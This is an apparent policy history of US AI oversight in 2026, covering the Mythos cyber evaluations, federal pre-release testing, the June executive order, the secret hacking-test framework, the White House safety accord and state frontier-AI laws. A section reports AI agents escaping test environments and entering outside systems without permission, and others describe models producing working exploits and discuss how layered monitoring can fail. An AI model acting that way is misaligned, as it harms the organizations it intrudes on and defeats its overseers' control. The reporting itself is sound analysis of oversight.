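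Google said that it was one of many companies supporting national security, and that offering its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to do so. It also said it still believed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In that statement, Google did not explain how it would learn of a violation, so it did not answer the employees' main objection.

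Google did turn down more direct weapons work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. The company cited a lack of resources, but according to press reports it withdrew after an internal ethics review.

### Why employees had less influence than in 2018

In 2018 employees persuaded Google to give up its contract for Project Maven, but in 2026 the company went ahead despite a letter from employees. One difference is that the 2026 protest was much smaller. About 5% of Alphabet's workforce signed the 2018 letter, compared with about 0.3% in 2026 (600 people out of roughly 190,000).

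Employees may still have cared about the issue even though fewer of them signed. Some Google employees had joined OpenAI staff in filing a brief in support of Anthropic that March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Signing a protest letter had also become riskier. Google fired about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and employees had fewer internal mailing lists and less bargaining power than in 2018. The added risk is a weaker explanation for leading AI researchers, because companies were competing for them more fiercely than ever.

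The money at stake explains little. Google's 2025 award was worth at most $200 million, or about 0.05% of Alphabet's more than $400 billion in annual revenue. That is a larger share than Google expected from Maven, but the company could easily have done without either. The prospect of future government business may have mattered more, although Google had also hoped for that in 2018.

Google's deletion of its pledges cannot be the main cause either, because the 2018 protesters won before Google had published its AI principles, when they had no written promise to cite.

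Fear of the government is a more plausible explanation. In 2018, Google risked losing contracts if it refused military work. By April 2026, it had seen officials try to cut Anthropic off from the federal government and every defense contractor for insisting on limits. This gave Google a strong reason to accept a clause denying it a veto. But Google had dropped its pledges a year before the Pentagon punished Anthropic, so it was already moving toward military work. It also left the drone contest with no known penalty. Declining a project may have been safer than selling the Pentagon a model and then restricting its use.

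The change in what Google's leaders wanted probably mattered most. In 2018 they tried to keep Maven quiet, and the protest hurt them by making it public. By 2025 they were openly arguing that technology companies should work with democratic governments, so employees could no longer embarrass them just by revealing that Google worked for the Pentagon.

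## Why Google, Microsoft and xAI joined federal testing in spring 2026

On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the federal testing center examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The Trump administration, which had opposed regulating AI, began to consider reviewing such models before release, and on June 2 the president signed an order for a voluntary process.

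### What Mythos could do

A software flaw becomes much more dangerous once someone writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to crash or take over a computer. Earlier models were better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and succeeded twice. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026).

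Carlini and colleagues, who tested Mythos for Anthropic, also used it to look for unknown flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read the code, run the program and test suspected flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

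Mythos also made these skills available to people who lacked them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to take control of a computer remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers could expect their own models to acquire it.

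Anthropic had a commercial interest in impressive results, and outsiders could not check most of them. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some findings, so that Anthropic could later prove it already had those findings. They also hired security contractors, who gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic generally sent contractors the most serious reports, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

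Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute provide more independent evidence. Mythos completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

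The simulated company had no security staff or defensive software to stop the attack, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

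### GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI soon had a comparable model. It released GPT-5.5 in late April and on May 7 began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained the Cyber version mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, according to the company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

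The first scores support this. On CyberGym, a benchmark that asks models to reproduce more than 1,500 known flaws, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 81.9%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to The Decoder. A later version of GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 85.6%, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It improved more on a test of turning flaws into exploits, scoring 39.5% against about 26% for GPT-5.5. Some of that gain may reflect fewer refusals.

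OpenAI gave an example of how much the refusals matter. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. A version for vetted security workers wrote one but refused to try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber used the exploit to break into a test server.

GPT-5.5 was already available before the May agreements, and British testers found it almost as capable as Mythos, so officials could no longer deal with the danger by watching Anthropic alone. The preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber came two days after the agreements, so its release cannot have caused them.

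### The reaction in Washington

In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives about Mythos, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*. Banks run a lot of old software, and a flaw in one widely used program could expose many banks at once.

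Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to the government and to selected companies that could use it to find and fix flaws. When Anthropic wanted to include more companies, the White House reportedly stopped it, citing national security. The law firm Jones Walker dated this to April 30.

Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. He noted that the government had not examined OpenAI's plans to widen access to GPT-5.5 as closely. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's ban on its products, so the dangers of Anthropic's model may not have been the only reason for the different treatment. Other developers could see that officials were willing to interfere with a release even without a licensing law.

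Administration officials disagreed about how far federal oversight of AI should go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that officials might approve AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded publicly that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

### The May agreements

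The new agreements let the testing center examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release and do research with the companies. NIST said the agreements would support "voluntary product improvements" and give officials a clear understanding of what AI could do and how American developers compared with foreign ones. Officials had also renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

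Testers often receive model versions with reduced safeguards, and they can work in classified environments, where officials can use secret knowledge of weapons and hacking methods. Both provisions matter especially for models like Mythos.

The center's own staff may not have that knowledge, so it brings in evaluators from other agencies. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security.

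The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before release, when a developer can most easily act on the results. It also did not say how long testers would have with each model or what would happen if they found a serious danger.

At the time, the center's director, Chris Fall, was newly appointed. Axios reported that the previous choice, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, had been pushed out after four days. On May 11 Rozen reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the agreements from its website without immediately explaining why. The agreements seem to have remained in effect, since CSIS still counted all three companies as participants in June.

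### The companies' reasons and other explanations

Microsoft gave the fullest explanation of the three companies. It said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national security risks depends on expertise only governments have. It also wanted to stay ahead of criminal misuse, such as AI-driven cyberattacks, and thought rigorous testing would build public trust.

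Microsoft planned to hand over models and to work with NIST on shared datasets and methods for provoking unexpected behavior and misuse. It compared this work to checking whether airbags and brakes work in dangerous driving conditions. The agreement also covered Microsoft's own frontier models, whereas in 2024 the company had mostly sold OpenAI's.

Google and xAI do not appear to have published similar explanations. xAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*, and Google did not immediately answer reporters. Google had told the White House in 2025 that it supported narrow national security tests by a company's home government. The May agreement fits that position, but the position does not explain the timing, because Google had held it for more than a year before signing.

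Outsiders linked the decision to the change in Washington. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering executive action, including clearance of new models before release. The companies must have begun negotiating before those reports, but they may have known what officials were discussing. Joining a voluntary program could help them argue that a compulsory one was unnecessary.

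This explanation is plausible for all three companies but incomplete. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute on the same day. An American threat of regulation would not have required that, so Microsoft's stated reasons may be sincere, even if pressure from Washington made the American agreement more urgent. For Google and xAI, outsiders have little evidence besides the timing.

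### The canceled signing

The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the guests were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, reportedly called the president that morning. He had earlier indicated that he would not oppose the order. But the night before the signing, he began to warn that officials could later make the voluntary reviews mandatory, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). He also feared that the reviews would amount to a licensing system and slow American companies.

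Accounts differ about who else objected. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that both men helped persuade the White House to cancel, partly through allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk called a similar report false and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

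If the reports about Musk are right, he opposed the order just over two weeks after xAI agreed to testing. A company can accept tests by the Commerce Department and still not want the NSA to decide which of its models need special treatment. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most experience with federal testing, had indicated that they supported the draft.

Sacks accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate. But he argued that government approval would solve "a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. That was true of Mythos, but his argument depended on every developer staying cautious, including any that fell behind and wanted to catch up.

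Trump also faced pressure from supporters who wanted more oversight. Days before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to require government testing and approval of powerful models. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published the day after the cancellation, 79% of Republican voters favored testing before release. The institute is not a neutral pollster, because it campaigns for stricter AI safety, but the result makes it hard to argue that Trump's voters opposed testing.

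### Bargaining over the review period

The draft order would have given the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days. Companies reportedly wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30. Fortune (2026) reported that the 30-day period was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

The length mattered because companies were releasing models so often. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cited an observation by Neil Chilson, an AI policy analyst, that there had recently been six releases in three months. If each of those models had gone through a full review, the average number under review at once would have been

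releases per day × days of review.

At six releases in 90 days, the government would have six models under review at once if each review took 90 days, two if it took 30 days, and about one if it took 14 days. It would need far more staff and computing power for 90-day reviews. A longer review would also put a participating company further behind rivals that did not take part.

Some objections were more practical. A technology industry source asked Axios whether a company could share a model with allied governments while American officials were reviewing it. This would have mattered to Google and Microsoft, which both worked with the British institute. The source also questioned why the Treasury, which had little experience finding software flaws, would have a leading role.

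Officials had also argued over who should evaluate models. The Commerce Department wanted its testing center to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted responsibility for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, noted one late change in Commerce's favor. The final text required agencies to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, while the draft had mentioned only the director. BGR otherwise considered the two texts practically the same.

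### What the June order set up

Trump signed the order privately on June 2. He put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the new process and gave them 60 days to create it. They had to consult the Commerce Department, but the text the White House published does not name the testing center.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold, but also makes the decision harder to dispute. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although the testing center could still examine it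 under the May agreements.

The agencies also had to design a framework that would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with officials to choose those partners.

The order does not define trusted partners, but their early access is meant to help secure critical infrastructure. In another section, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the flaws and distribute patches.

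The statement that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and agencies keep their existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

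### One model from benchmark to release

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model with strong hacking skills. The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered and no length for the trusted partners' early access, so the 10 and 45 days used here are invented.

| Day | What happens | What the developer could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer asks whether the model is covered | Release it without asking |
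| 10 | The NSA's director decides that it passes the threshold | Release it anyway |
| 10 to 40 | Federal staff test it | Refuse access or withdraw it |
| 40 | Banks, utilities and software makers receive it and start fixing flaws | Choose partners without the government |
| 85 | The public receives it | Keep it private for longer |

If b is the number of days the decision takes, g the government's period of access and p the partners', the public release comes on day

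b + g + p = 10 + 30 + 45 = 85.

The government's access accounts for 30 of the 85 days. A developer that had planned to release the model straight to the public loses much more than one that would have given partners early access anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

It is unclear how much time the negotiations saved this developer. Press accounts said the draft's 90 days ran up to public release. If partners could have used the model during that time, the public would have received it on day 100, only 15 days later than under the order. BGR compared the two periods as if both ended when partners received the model. On that reading, the draft would have delayed public release to day 145, and the negotiations saved 60 days.

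The model may also change after the NSA has judged it. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, and a newer version of Mythos did much better in the British simulations a month after the first. In the example, the version that partners receive on day 40 could be considerably better at hacking than the one the NSA judged on day 10. The order does not specify when a new version needs a new decision.

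A model that falls below the threshold leaves the process on day 10. If a model passes the threshold and federal staff then find a serious danger, the order gives them no power to make the developer fix it or delay the release. They could ask the developer to wait, and most developers would probably take the request seriously.

### Hard to refuse or too weak

Industry critics worried that companies would not really be free to stay out. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, said the fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory remained after the changes. Officials would also help decide who got a powerful model first. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought this could let the government pick winners and losers, since a company without early access might be less prepared for new attacks.

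The government's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry more credible. A developer that skipped the review might reasonably fear losing federal business or having officials block its next release. But the White House reportedly limited access to Mythos before the order existed, so refusing to create a formal process would not have removed such pressure. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without a formal process, companies would have to deal with officials case by case, with no stable rules. They supported the draft for that reason, though they accepted that a 90-day review had real drawbacks.

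Other critics thought the order was too weak. CSIS doubted that it would change how developers dealt with the government, because five of the largest had already agreed to testing. Tech Policy Press objected that under the draft, people who used AI to break into computers faced prosecution, while the companies that built it could choose whether to take part. The final order kept this imbalance.

The order added to the May agreements by bringing in agencies with far more hacking expertise than the testing center and planning a way to get powerful models to defenders before attackers had them. But cooperation is voluntary, and the careless developers whose cooperation matters most are the least likely to give it. A cautious developer would probably hold back a model like Mythos even without the order.

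Some companies can therefore refuse the process more easily than others. Google and Microsoft sell to many federal agencies and could lose a lot of business by offending them. A developer with few government customers could refuse more easily, especially if it published its model's weights, because officials could not recall the weights after release. Meta, for example, had not signed a testing agreement by the time of the order.

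The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public therefore cannot check its details, which could make it stricter or looser in practice.

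## Federal testing and the safety accord, June to December 2026

After President Trump signed the June 2 order, federal staff had two ways to examine unreleased AI models. The testing center kept its agreements with five developers, and the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began building a classified process to judge how well a model can hack. Over the next six months, the administration kept most of the results and the rules of the new process secret. In September, it persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord that leaves the checking to them.

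### The end of public assessments

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the testing center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinates White House computer security policy, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center could still test models and share its findings within the government.

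Officials had some reason for caution. They feared that people would use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed report could help an attacker choose the right model. But the center could have published its main conclusions without the dangerous details. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials also believed the June order gave work the center was already doing to a new group. The pause may therefore partly reflect a struggle over who reviews models.

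The center continued to publish some work. It released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 on July 17 and Kimi K3 on July 23. NIST later posted an item on a third, GLM-5.3, and issued guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. It is also taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

The assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also showed how dangerous American models had become. The center and Britain's AI Security Institute compared Kimi K3 with leading American models after switching off some of the American models' safeguards. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers also gave the models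 41 known flaws in software that runs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about half of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 failed to do so with any of them.

Members of both parties objected to the pause. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross on June 30 that publishing findings helps other researchers and had made businesses aware of security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to study these subjects and publish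 its findings where appropriate.

The government has not published a list of the models it has tested, so outsiders cannot tell which American models federal staff have tested since June. A senior official told Politico in September that the United States wanted to review every new frontier model before its allies did, which suggests that the tests continued. The center's last full public report on an American model before release appears to be the one on OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, about 18 months before the pause began.

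### The August framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework for the new hacking tests "was complete by the deadline". The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

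Only participating companies can read the framework. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies with testing agreements when Trump signed the June order, so the framework may extend to companies the center had not reached. Nvidia mainly sells chips, but it also publishes models whose weights anyone can download. Officials and companies discussed such models at the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but the public does not know what they decided.

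Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The June order also calls for rules on confidentiality, security and access for up to 30 days. The public does not know how good at hacking a model must be to count as covered, or whether a foreign government can be one of the "trusted partners" that receive it early. Even developers that take part may not see every assessment, because the NSA's director decides when to share them.

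Secrecy makes more sense for the test questions than for the procedure. The order requires officials to classify the benchmark but does not require them to hide the rest of the framework. A small developer that was not invited in August cannot plan for a review whose rules it has not seen, and Congress cannot easily judge whether the rules are good.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

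The Next Web argued that the secret benchmark, the undisclosed threshold and the 30-day preview together create a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies can't publicly challenge. This is partly right, because although the tests are voluntary, officials have other ways to stop a release, and a developer that has seen them used may not feel free to refuse testing. Ten days after signing the order, the administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest models. Sy and Hudgins called this unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

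The framework may also be too much work for the agencies that run it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reported that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The NSA has far more hacking expertise, but CISA is the agency that normally works with the power companies, hospitals and other critical infrastructure operators that are supposed to benefit from early access.

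### Agents that entered outside systems

During 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organizations' computers without permission. By late September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into outside systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Khanna cited reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had escaped from a test environment in August.

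These incidents exposed a gap in federal testing. A developer usually tests a model's hacking skills by giving it a target inside an isolated network. If the isolation fails, the model may attack real computers, possibly weeks before the developer shows it to any official. The government's tests measure how well a model can hack, but they do not necessarily show whether the developer can keep it under control during testing.

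The disclosures also made it harder for the administration to leave safety to the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The midterm elections were six weeks away, and many communities were already angry about data centers and electricity costs, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

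### Britain's access to new models

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the U.S. government had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The head of that office had helped stop the center's public reports, and the office later refused to release the framework documents.

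A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, and that the policy existed "because they're American companies". Anthropic appeared to follow the policy. It made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a group of American organizations, not to the British institute, and said it was working with the U.S. government to widen access.

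The administration's reason is understandable for a model that can find flaws in almost any widely used program. Every organization that receives the model is another place it could leak from, and American agencies want time to fix their own systems first. But the British institute tests models for dangers, and it had been receiving American models before release since at least 2024. Its tests of Mythos in April provided the best independent evidence of how well the model could hack. If American agencies get a model first and publish nothing, and the British have to wait, customers may start using it before anyone outside the company has published an assessment.

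The request was also awkward for the companies, which had built a relationship with British testers who found flaws they wanted to fix. The White House did not need a law to interrupt that relationship. Anthropic was in a weak position to object, because the government had cut off its foreign customers in June and was still fighting it in court over the Pentagon's ban. Politico's report covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether officials also asked Google, whose AI laboratory is based in London, or Microsoft, which signed its own agreement with the British institute in May.

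The British institute had regained access by December, when it published results from its tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The two governments had also continued to work together on Chinese models, including Kimi K3. In 2024, though, they had tested unreleased American models together.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

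On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had agreed to federal testing in May, was not among the six companies. Trump used "super intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence, and that day he ordered federal agencies to do the same. Researchers usually reserve the term for a system much more capable than any human, but the government now applies it to ordinary AI as well.

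The text fills about a page. It says that companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from entering outside systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
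3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Suppose an agent breaks out of a test environment. The first layer should detect this and stop the agent. If the alarm doesn't work, the internal team should have found the fault in an earlier check, and if it didn't, the outside auditor should have. If managers knew about the fault and ignored it, the board committee should have made them act.

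Extra layers help most when each can notice what the others miss. Imagine that the controls, the internal team and the auditor each overlook a serious fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will overlook it only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, of the time.

But if the team and the auditor rely on records that the controls produce, they may miss the same faults the controls miss, and the figure could stay close to 20%. An auditor therefore needs to run its own tests and see more than the company chooses to show it. Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no rule about what auditors must be able to see.

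The fourth layer addresses the risk that executives will dismiss safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If so, OpenAI's staff had seen the danger, and better monitoring alone would not have helped. Directors who heard the warnings directly might have insisted on changes, although they would also have had to accept the consequences of slowing down.

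The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and contains no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. None of the four layers requires a company to show a model to the government or send officials an auditor's report. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

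The accord is stricter in some ways than the White House commitments of 2023, which did not require independent audits or make company directors responsible for safety. But the 2023 signatories promised to publish reports on their models and to work toward sharing information about risks with governments. Without a similar duty on companies to publish, outsiders may struggle to score the accord as Wang and colleagues scored the earlier promises.

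The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who had helped persuade Trump to cancel the first signing of the June order, treated the accord as a success and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both could be right, because a company can take responsibility for its models without being answerable to anyone outside the company.

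The table compares the accord with the two federal testing arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who examines the models or controls | Main subject | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | The testing center and specialists from other agencies | Hacking, biological and chemical dangers | Officials and the developer |
| August framework | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models it covers | Hacking ability | Officials, and the developer when the NSA's director approves |
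| September accord | Company staff, outside auditors and a board committee | The company's own controls | The company and its auditors |

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Five days later, on October 4, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The group coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

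The Super Intelligence Force's members include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Neither article named anyone from the testing center or the Commerce Department.

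Trump's announcement gave the task force a coordinating role, and any power to punish a company still belongs to its members' agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can bring a case against a company that breaks a public promise, which might include a promise in the accord. Michael wrote the Pentagon memo that justified excluding Anthropic. A company that shows the task force evidence of a problem would be showing it to officials who can sue the company or stop buying from it.

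Because the task force reports directly to the president, it could still settle who is responsible for examining models. Since 2025 the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies, the Treasury and the White House have all claimed some of that responsibility, and companies have complained that they don't know whom to deal with. But coordination alone would not give the government more people who know how to test a model.

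### The testing center's condition

The center took its present name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026 to fit Trump's new vocabulary. The duties that NIST lists for it hardly changed.

The center still receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, the Associated Press reported on November 8 in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The AI Action Plan alone gave the American center 17 tasks, so even its whole budget would provide less than $600,000 a year for each. The center can't easily grow, either. At the end of September, none of its six teams, including those for hacking and for chemical and biological risks, was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

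The center has also struggled to keep a leader. After Collin Burns was removed in April, Chris Fall served as director for about three months before resigning in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has run the center since then alongside his main job. A company that hands over an unreleased model has to trust the people who receive it, which is harder when the person in charge keeps changing.

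Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Officially, the center still reports to NIST's director. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current employees from repercussions, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political staff could change or play down findings that embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, said she hoped that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy on such powerful technology. Officials could also use an unfavorable test result to justify acting against a company the White House already wanted to punish. They removed Burns partly out of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Transformer.

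Others told the Associated Press that a closer relationship with the White House could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit. Being part of the Commerce Department did not protect the center in June, when White House officials stopped its reports, and it had little say in the order that took Anthropic's models offline. Staff who regularly speak to the president's advisers might at least be able to explain a test result before the advisers act on it. But by November the center had received no extra money from the arrangement and was still not publishing assessments of new American models.

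Some companies want a stronger center. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A large developer has good reasons to prefer competent testers, who find real flaws and waste less of its time.

### State laws on frontier models

While the federal government relied on promises, three states passed laws that bind the largest developers. The first was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the White House accord. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report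 serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. New York had opened registration for these developers by November.

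Illinois went further on auditing. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. No state had required this before, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The third layer of the White House accord calls for something similar, but only Illinois makes the audit a legal requirement.

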